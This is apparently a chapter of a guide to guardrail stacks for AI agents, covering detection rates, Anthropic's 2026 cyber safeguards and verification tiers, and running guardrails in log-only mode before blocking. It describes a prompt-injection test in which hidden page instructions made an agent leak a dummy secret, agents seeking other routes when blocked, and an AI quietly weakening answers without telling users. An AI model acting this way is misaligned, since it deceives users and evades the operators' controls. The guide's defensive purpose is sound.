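If users of the email agent were no more attentive than the testers, asking them would cut balanced mode's detection rate from 97% to 13%. They would probably do better, because the testers had no code or data of their own at risk and an ordinary permission prompt doesn't tell the user that a filter has objected. Anthropic also had an interest in the outcome, since it published the results to support making auto mode the default.

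A tired reviewer catches little of what a good classifier misses. Auto mode missed 116 of the dangerous commands, and the testers rejected only six of those. If their mistakes had been independent of the classifier's, they would have rejected about 16.

Evidence from real use supports the same conclusion but is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

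People seem to pay more attention to fewer, larger questions. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the agent's plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. Some of those rejections must reflect a preference for a different plan rather than a safety concern. Still, an operator can control the number of questions. If every flagged call led to a question, a legitimate 50-call task would produce an average of 2.4 questions in balanced mode and 9.3 in strict mode.

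The user must also be able to answer the question. A programmer may be able to judge a shell command, but Anthropic didn't expect that of office workers using Cowork, so it put the agent's commands in a virtual machine with fixed limits. "Send the Baker contract to this outside address?" is a fair question for the owner of the inbox. Asking the same person to approve an encoded web request would only shift the blame for a mistake onto them. Anthropic still recommends that users review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live infrastructure.

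### Blocked security work in 2026

An operator can also set different modes for different users. This matters most in areas like cybersecurity, where attackers and legitimate users send the same requests because both have to find a flaw in a program before they can exploit or fix it.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with classifiers that blocked many security requests. Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, went only to a small group of organisations that defend important software. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Anthropic deliberately set the classifiers to block some requests it knew were probably harmless, so that fewer dangerous ones would get through. Anthropic made this "safety margin" larger than in any earlier launch and accepted that users would find it frustrating, because the alternative was to withhold the model's other capabilities.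 The margin also means that someone who gets slightly past the classifiers will usually reach only harmless material.

Three days after Fable 5 launched, the US government restricted foreign access to it because Amazon researchers had found a way around the safeguards. Anthropic suspended the model for everyone. It returned on 1 July with a new classifier that stopped the reported method more than 99% of the time. Anthropic acknowledged that this classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. A blocked request goes to an older model, Opus 4.8, and the user receives a notice.

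Anthropic said many users complained that the safeguards were too broad. Fortune (2026) reported a different complaint about another Fable 5 restriction, which weakened some answers without telling the user. Anthropic estimated that this restriction would affect about 0.03% of traffic, but critics objected that a tool should either do what the user asks or openly refuse. Hidden interventions are also bad for the operator, because users can't report a false alarm they don't know about.

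./techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026) describes how a developer asked Claude Code to look for security problems in a product he was responsible for. It found one that needed a one-line fix, and then the safeguards stopped it from continuing. He objected to the exemption process because it required identity documents, a wait of several days and the storage of his data. He instead used GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, to confirm and fix the flaw.

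This looks like an ordinary false positive. Anthropic divides security requests into four categories. The classifiers should block prohibited uses, such as building ransomware. They should also block high-risk work, such as penetration testing (authorised attacks on a system to find its weaknesses), until Anthropic has better ways to limit it to trusted users. They often allow low-risk work, such as finding flaws that other models can already find, though the safety margin blocks a large fraction of it. Fixing a known flaw belongs in the benign category, which the classifiers aren't meant to block.

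Anthropic says in *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) that its generally available models "block most cyber work" because a malicious user could exploit the same abilities that a defender needs. In October 2026, the company introduced three levels of access for verified users. Defense Access covers work such as analysing malware and confirming vulnerabilities. Red Team Access adds authorised attacks, and Specialized Access covers tests of critical systems such as power grids.

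Anthropic tested the levels on ten simulated attack challenges, with five attempts at each. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) and ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) report the results.

| Access | Attempts blocked (of 50) | Attempts completed (of 50) |
|---|---:|---:|
| General | 50 | 0 |
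| Defense | 46 | 4 |
| Red Team | 0 | 34 |

With no safeguards, the model completed 67.6% of attempts, about the same as under Red Team Access. The test shows that the same model can have very different modes for different users. It doesn't measure false positives for defenders, because every challenge was an offensive operation that Defense Access is supposed to restrict.

Verification has drawbacks. Under Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, individuals have to show government identification and can apply only for Defense Access. Most participants must let Anthropic retain their data. Anthropic aims to decide within two days for Defense Access and two weeks for Red Team Access, but high demand has slowed Red Team decisions. Approved users may still have some requests wrongly blocked. Helton's *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* compares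 the programme to the identity checks banks carry out before opening an account. A verified identity can justify a looser mode for the user's own requests, but it doesn't make an email from a stranger any safer, so protection against indirect injection should stay the same.

### Strict or permissive by default

Strict defaults make the most sense when a single miss could be catastrophic. The harm from a false block is limited because the user can rephrase, use another model or apply for access. A successful attack on a power grid could do far more harm than 6,345 interrupted requests. Anthropic gave this reason for accepting many false positives on biology questions. An attacker also needs only one success. An operator can loosen a strict default later but can't recall leaked data.

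However, a block prevents harm only if the attacker can't get the same result elsewhere. In Anthropic's own tests, several less capable models could find the vulnerabilities in the Amazon report. In such cases *M* should include only the additional harm that the model makes possible, which may be close to nothing, while defenders still lose just as much from false blocks. That loss can be large. According to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*, organisations with access to Mythos found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July 2026. The count comes from Anthropic's survey of its partners, but even a small fraction of it would be a lot of flaws to leave unfixed.

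Users also switch off protection that gets in their way. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission prompts, and 62% of users have at some point used that mode or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands. A strict mode with a 99% detection rate provides no protection in sessions where the user has turned it off.

Much of the disagreement is therefore about how much a harmful request that gets through would add to what an attacker can already do. Anthropic's written policy takes this into account. It aims to block searches for vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't find and to allow much of the rest. A strict default is easy to defend for those searches, particularly if legitimate users can get verified quickly. It is much harder to defend for a developer's one-line fix, because an attacker would gain almost nothing from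 it and the guardrails would block someone trying to remove a vulnerability.

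## Running in log-only mode, then starting to block

To choose a mode, an operator needs error rates measured on the application's own traffic. In log-only mode, the layers vote on live requests and the combiner reaches a decision, but every request goes ahead. The procedure has six steps.

1. Write down the exit criteria, which are the results that would justify starting to block.
2. Run every layer on live traffic, and record each vote along with the combined decision.
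3. Review the would-be blocks (requests that the stack would have blocked).
4. Replay the stored votes under each policy mode, and pick a mode.
5. Check that mode on fresh traffic and on planted attacks.
6. Start blocking in stages.

Live traffic contains requests that nobody thought to put in a test set. *BACGUARD* (2026) describes a guardrail that stops users of a web application from accessing data without permission. When its developers used an automated browser to run the application, it called parts of the application that their synthetic test requests had missed.

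*Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) reports a similar surprise with a checker that watched a live AI agent. One of its rules looked for repeated boilerplate, a sign of made-up text. On the first day in log-only mode, the rule wrongly flagged a star-rating field that about ten sources legitimately shared. The developers fixed the error the same day. With enforcement on, the false alarm would have come back daily.

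### What to record

A log entry for the accountant's email might look like this, on a day when the judge timed out.

```
request 8841    task 512    tool call: send mail with attachment

layer           result            score   version             time
pattern rules   allow             -       rules 14            0.4 ms
classifier      warn              0.83    model 2.1           31 ms
judge           failed: timeout   -       model 7, prompt 3   2,000 ms
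policy check    warn              -       policy 9            1 ms

decision in balanced mode: block (not enforced)
```

The operator needs the score to try other cut-offs later, the version to tell whether a change in the votes came from the traffic or a vendor's update, and the task number to count interrupted tasks as well as blocked requests.

A timeout needs its own log entry so that nobody mistakes it for an allow vote. Cloudflare's detectors, for example, run in parallel, and after two seconds the firewall uses only the results that have arrived, according to Radwan and Deschamps in *Block unsafe prompts targeting your LLM endpoints with Firewall for AI*.

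During this period, every layer of a cascade has to run, even when an early layer has already decided the request. In the earlier cascade, the classifier passed only about one request in 40 to the judge. If the operator logs that cascade unchanged, the log will have no judge vote for the other 39. Nobody can then calculate how a veto or a vote count would have decided those requests, or how many attacks the judge would have caught after the classifier cleared them.

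Running the judge on every request multiplies its cost by about 40. A cheaper plan is to run it on every request the classifier flags and a random 5% of the rest, which takes about 7,900 judge calls per 100,000 requests. The estimates are rougher because each result from the random sample stands for 20 requests. Commercial checks may also cost money even when they block nothing. According to *GuardrailWord*, an AWS reference page, customers don't pay for a check that is switched off, which implies they pay for one that only logs.

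Logging also reduces privacy, because reviewers have to read requests to judge them, and for the email agent that means reading other people's mail. An operator can keep the votes and scores for every request but the text only for would-be blocks and a small random sample, encrypt that text, and delete it after review. Otherwise the log will fill up with the same passwords that the scanner is there to protect. But once the text of old requests is deleted, the operator can't run a new layer on them.

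If a layer runs on another company's servers, that company also receives the text. *Rolling Out AI Gateway Guardrails* (Lin, 2026), a gateway vendor's guide, advises checking the service's region and retention period before sending it sensitive prompts.

### Reviewing would-be blocks and replaying the votes

Reviewers label each would-be block as an attack, legitimate or unclear. They should do this before seeing the votes, which could sway them. Some requests will stay unclear, such as the two accountant emails, which only the user can tell apart. The operator can ask the user, or calculate the false-positive rate twice, counting the unclear requests first as legitimate and then as attacks.

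A request that the stack would have let through can't be a false positive, so reviewers can measure the false-positive rate by reading only the would-be blocks, and a random sample of those is often enough. In the four-layer example, balanced mode would block 4,924 of 100,000 requests. If reviewers read a random 400 of these and find that 392 are legitimate, then 98% of the would-be blocks are false, give or take 1.4 percentage points. The false-positive rate is therefore about 4.8%, with a sampling error of less than 0.1 percentage points.

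In this invented example, the operator of the email agent logs 20,000 requests over two weeks. Reviewers read all 783 requests on which at least one layer voted warn or block, and find nine attacks. The operator also sends 400 planted attacks through the stack, counts them separately, and applies each rule to the stored votes.

| Rule | Legitimate requests blocked | False-positive rate | Live attacks blocked (of 9 found) | Planted attacks blocked (of 400) |
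|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Strict | 774 | 3.9% | 9 | 388 |
| Balanced | 162 | 0.81% | 8 | 372 |
| Veto alone | 114 | 0.57% | 7 | 356 |
| One block and a second flag | 30 | 0.15% | 6 | 328 |
| Permissive | 9 | 0.05% | 4 | 252 |

All five rows come from a single run. The operator can test other cut-offs in the same way if the log includes the scores. AWS's *Use the InvokeGuardrailChecks API in your application* describes a service suited to this. It returns a score between 0 and 1 for each check and leaves every decision to the application.

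The live attacks can't provide a detection rate because reviewers read only requests that at least one layer had flagged. Strict mode was therefore bound to block all nine, and the table omits any attack that every layer missed. Finding such attacks by reading the allowed requests would be very slow. In the four-layer example, balanced mode misses about three attacks in 100,000 requests, so a reviewer would have to read about 32,000 allowed requests to find one.

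The planted attacks fill that gap, at least for the kinds of attack the operator thought to include. Balanced mode blocked 372 of the 400, or 93%, with a margin of error of about 2.5 points.

Planted attacks should run on a test account with fake data, because guardrails in log-only mode won't block them. *Securing AI agents*, a post by Matsuzaki for the monitoring company Datadog, describes a test in which a user asked an agent to summarize a page that contained hidden instructions to reveal a dummy secret. With blocking off, Datadog's guardrail raised an alert at four of six checks, but the agent still put the secret in its answer.

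### How much traffic is enough

If the true false-positive rate is *F* and requests are independent, the chance of seeing no false positives in *n* legitimate requests is (1 − *F*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that a clean run leaves plausible:

95% upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*.

The earlier figure of 3,000 clean requests for a bound of 0.1% comes from this formula. One false positive among them would raise the bound to 0.16%, and three would raise it to 0.26%. *BACGUARD* blocked none of 1,732 benign requests, so the formula gives a bound of 0.17%. The paper reports 0.22%, which matches a more cautious two-sided method.

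An operator who expects some false positives and wants to know the rate within a margin *d* needs

*n* = 1.96² × *F*(1 − *F*) / *d*².

Estimating a rate of 1% to within 0.2 percentage points takes about 9,500 legitimate requests. At 100 requests a day, collecting them would take more than three months, while the 3,000 needed for the upper bound would take one month. A small application may have to accept a wider margin.

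Both formulas assume independent requests, but an agent makes many related requests within each task. If each task produces 20 requests, 3,000 requests come from only 150 tasks. In the worst case, where false alarms affect either every request in a task or none, a run with no false alarms shows only that fewer than 2% of tasks are affected. The operator should therefore count tasks and users as well as requests.

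The log-only run also has to last long enough to include rare kinds of work. After the fix to the star-rating rule, the checker in *Mechanizing the User's Eye* ran for 26 days without an alarm. That is encouraging, but a checker that raised a false alarm on one day in nine would still have about a 5% chance of going 26 days without one. A month without alarms also doesn't show whether the checker would catch a real fault.

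### What log-only mode can't show

Blocking changes what people and agents do next. A user whose request is blocked may rephrase it, give up or switch to another tool. If each of the 30 false blocks in the table led to two more attempts, and the stack blocked those too, the false-positive rate would triple from 0.15% to 0.45%. Agents also look for other routes when blocked, as Anthropic reports Claude does, so once the stack starts blocking, it will receive tool calls that never appeared in the log.

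Other requests in the log would not have happened if the guardrail had been blocking. In Matsuzaki's test, a single injection led to four alerts in one task. Blocking would have removed the hidden instruction at the first alert, and the agent would have had no reason to fetch the secret. Counting the alerts as four attacks would overstate how often the agent is attacked.

Attackers have no reason to adapt while everything gets through. Once blocking starts, they can learn from each refusal, so the guardrails may catch a smaller share of their attacks than of the planted ones.

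Log-only mode also hides the effects of layers that change a request. If a layer normally masks names and account numbers before the text reaches the judge, the judge receives the original text during the log-only run, and its recorded vote may differ from its vote on the masked text. Such changes probably caused the extra refusals in Alotaibi and Ahmed's assembled stack. An operator can test for them by sending copies of requests through a separate stack that applies the changes.

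Log-only mode also may not expose users to the delays that blocking causes. Lin explains that his company's gateway holds back streamed answers when it enforces an output check, but not when it only monitors. In Matsuzaki's test, each check took between 1.5 and 2.2 seconds, and the checks for one user request took more than ten seconds in total. An operator who runs the checks in the background can add up the recorded times, but needs a trial with real waiting to find out whether users tolerate them.

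### What to block from the first day

Harmful requests go through during a log-only run. In the email example, the agent received at least nine attacks in two weeks, and the guardrails blocked none of them.

Blocking from the first day makes sense when the damage would be permanent and a guardrail can detect the hazard with few false alarms. Suppose the agent sends 5,000 messages in two weeks, one of them contains a password, and the scanner wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. Blocking would stop about five legitimate messages. Only logging would let the password out, which is worse for almost any company. Blocking from the first day also suits messages to a short list of forbidden recipients and commands that delete a whole database.

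A new injection classifier is a poor candidate for blocking from the start, because nobody yet knows how many legitimate emails it would stop. Until the operator knows, it is safer to limit what the agent can do, for instance by having it save messages to outside addresses as drafts for the user to send. If the new stack replaces an older one, the older one should keep blocking while the new one logs.

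In AgentCore, AWS's service for running agents, each rule about tool calls is either active or log-only. The service evaluates both kinds on every request but enforces only the active ones, so an operator can enforce the rule on forbidden recipients from the start and keep the rest in log-only mode. Only rules that forbid something are safe to switch to log-only. The service refuses any call that no active rule permits, so making a permitting rule log-only could block legitimate calls.

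### Precedents in older software

Administrators of other security software have long tested policies before enforcing them. *TOMOYO Linux* (Harada, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2026), an English translation of a 2012 paper, describes the sequence for the access-control system mentioned earlier. In learning mode, the system allows everything and adds a permission to the policy for whatever each program does. The administrator then checks the policy and switches to permissive mode, which still allows everything but reveals missing permissions. The last step is to switch to enforcing mode.

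In a trial on a web server, the learning period alone took about two weeks. Even a long period can miss monthly jobs and disaster recovery, so Harada and colleagues suggest moving the system clock forward to trigger the jobs and deliberately causing faults to trigger the recovery. Similarly, the operator of an email agent could replay last month's invoices if the log-only run doesn't include the end of a month.

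If an attack happens during learning mode, the system writes a permission for it, which stays in place unless the administrator notices and removes it. A guardrail operator who adds an exception for every alert without reading the request risks allowing attacks in the same way.

Web developers use a similar method for content security policies, which restrict where a page may load scripts and other material from. MDN's *Content-Security-Policy-Report-Only header* explains that a site can send its policy under a report-only header, which makes the browser report violations without enforcing the policy. The header does nothing unless the site also specifies where to send the reports. A guardrail's logging can fail silently too, so the operator should send a test attack on the first day and confirm that it appears in the log.

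Kubernetes, which runs software across many machines, can apply three security policy modes at once. According to Kubernetes' *Pod Security Admission*, enforce mode rejects a workload that violates the policy, audit mode records the violation, and warn mode notifies the user. Each mode can have its own level of strictness, and Kubernetes' *Enforcing Pod Security Standards* recommends setting audit and warn to the level the administrator eventually wants to enforce. A guardrail stack can similarly enforce permissive mode while logging what balanced mode would have blocked.

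### Log-only settings in guardrail products

Three large vendors offer a log-only setting, which AWS describes in *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, Google Cloud in *Configure floor settings* and Cloudflare in *Log mode versus production mode*.

| Product | Setting | What the operator can see |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | detect mode, with the action set to "NONE" | each filter's finding and confidence, returned with the response |
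| Google Model Armor | "Inspect only" | all prompts, answers and detector results, if Cloud Logging is on |
| Cloudflare AI Security for Apps | log mode | the full request in encrypted form, with detection results |

An example from AWS shows why such a trial is useful. An operator sets the filter for violent content to high strength. At that setting, the filter blocks text even when its confidence is low, though "high strength" can sound as if it means blocking only clear cases. In detect mode, the operator sees the low-confidence finding and can reduce the strength before users are affected. The same product has a separate masking action, but a filter set to mask isn't in log-only mode because it changes the text.

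Cloudflare's log mode has three fixed rules, for personal data, unsafe topics and prompt injection, and doesn't record the model's answers. The operator uses the logged scores to write more exact blocking rules. The blocking rules store only metadata, so an operator who turns log mode off after starting to block will have no prompts to read when a user complains. Cloudflare allows customers to leave log mode on. A custom rule can also log instead of block, but only on Enterprise plans, according to Cloudflare's *Get started with AI Security for Apps*.

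Operators can easily start blocking by accident. A test version of Google Cloud's software library treats an unspecified enforcement type as "inspect and block". New AgentCore rules are active by default, and Lin's gateway blocks if the operator leaves out the mode.

### Exit criteria

The operator should set the exit criteria before seeing any results, because they may later be tempted to stop on the first good day or relax a limit that the stack has just missed. How strict the limit on each type of error should be depends on how harmful that error is relative to the other. For general injection attacks, the email agent's operator might require the following:

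| Measure | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Duration | two weeks, including the end of a month |
| False-positive rate, 95% upper bound | below 0.25% |
| Planted attacks blocked | at least 75% |
| Checks that time out | below 0.5% |
| Recurring false alarms | all fixed or assigned to a named person |

Of the five rules in the replay table, only "one block and a second flag" meets both error limits. Its 30 false positives give an upper bound of 0.20% on the false positive rate, and it blocked 82% of the planted attacks. Balanced mode has too many false positives, and permissive mode misses too many attacks.

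That result needs a second test, because the operator picked the rule, and perhaps adjusted cut-offs and patterns, using the same data. The operator can make all the changes after the first week and use only the second week to check them. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* went further and fixed the dates and the rules for excluding days before anyone read the data.

A stack can also stay in log-only mode for too long. Lin warns against leaving a critical policy in that mode just because a dashboard shows activity. It helps to set a deadline for deciding whether to start blocking, even if the decision is to replace a layer and start again.

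### Starting to block

The layers with the fewest false positives in the log should start blocking first. For the email agent, the password scanner is already blocking, so the rule that requires a second flag comes next. The stricter settings for attachments can wait until that rule has run for a while.

Blocking can then start with a small share of users. Splitting by user is better than splitting by request, because an agent will behave unpredictably if blocking is active for only some of its calls. The operator can then compare how often users with and without blocking abandon tasks or contact support, which shows effects of blocking that log-only mode can't.

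The operator won't learn much about the false-positive rate by turning on blocking for a small share of users. The email agent handles about 1,400 requests a day, so 5% of its users would produce about 490 requests in a week. At a false-positive rate of 0.15%, the operator should expect fewer than one false block in that week, compared with about four in a week at 25% of users. The week at 5% mainly tests whether the error message appears, the agent recovers and the appeal reaches somebody.

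Users need a way to appeal a block. The block message should tell them that a guardrail stopped the request, so that they don't mistake it for a network fault, and give a reference number that a reviewer can use to find the log entry. It shouldn't repeat the text that triggered the block, which might be a secret. Appeals also provide labelled false positives with little extra work, though many users won't file one. Attackers can appeal too, so an appeal alone shouldn't be enough to release a request.

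Some appeals will lead to exceptions. Each exception should cover as little as possible, for example one sender and one layer, and should have an owner and an expiry date. The stack should still log the votes on excepted requests. Kubernetes skips all three of its modes for an exempt user, so an administrator gets no warning if someone misuses the exemption. Its documentation advises against exempting service accounts that create workloads for other people, because that exempts everyone who can request workloads through them. An exception for the email agent's own account would be just as broad, since anyone can send it an email.

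The last decision to make before blocking starts is when to roll back. In the replay, the chosen rule blocked 36 requests in two weeks, or about 2.6 a day. If blocks were independent, nine or more in one day would happen by chance less than once a year, so nine blocks in a day is a reasonable trigger. Real blocks cluster, so the trigger will go off more often than that.

A person should read a few of the blocked requests before rolling back, because an increase in blocks could be a real attack. With an automatic rollback, an attacker could send nine obvious attacks, wait for the stack to stop blocking and then send the tenth. Rolling back should return the affected layers to log-only mode and leave the password scanner on.

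### Signs of trouble afterwards

A sole block is one that wouldn't have happened without a particular layer's vote. The operator can find these by replaying the log without that layer.

| Sign | Likely cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The block rate jumps | a model update, a new text format or an attack | compare votes by layer and version, then read 20 of the new blocks |
| One layer causes most sole blocks | its block cut-off is too low, or it is the only layer for its hazard | review its sole blocks and replay them with a higher cut-off |
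| Exceptions keep growing | a rule conflicts with ordinary work | group the exceptions by layer and rewrite the rule behind the largest group |
| Timeouts rise | longer inputs, an overloaded service or deliberate abuse | compare timeouts with input length and sender |
| Blocks almost stop | a layer has crashed and fails open | send a planted attack and look for each layer's vote |

None of these signs is proof by itself. A password scanner should cause nearly all the sole blocks for leaked passwords, because no other layer looks for them. The number of exceptions can also grow because more people are using the agent.

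A changed model, layer or cut-off needs a new log-only run. This includes changes to the model that the guardrails protect, because a new version may phrase its tool calls differently. The old version of the stack can keep blocking during that run. Kubernetes likewise recommends that administrators who enforce an older version of a policy set audit and warn to the latest one. Traceable's commercial firewall puts every new or updated rule into a testing state by default, according to its documentation, *AI Firewall Policies*.

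The second run takes less work than the first, because reviewers only have to read the requests on which the two versions disagree. If the old and new classifiers lead to different decisions on 120 of 20,000 requests, those 120 contain every false positive that the new version adds or removes. When changing a cut-off, the operator can first apply the new one to the stored scores and reject a bad choice within minutes, but still needs to test it on fresh traffic before it blocks anything.
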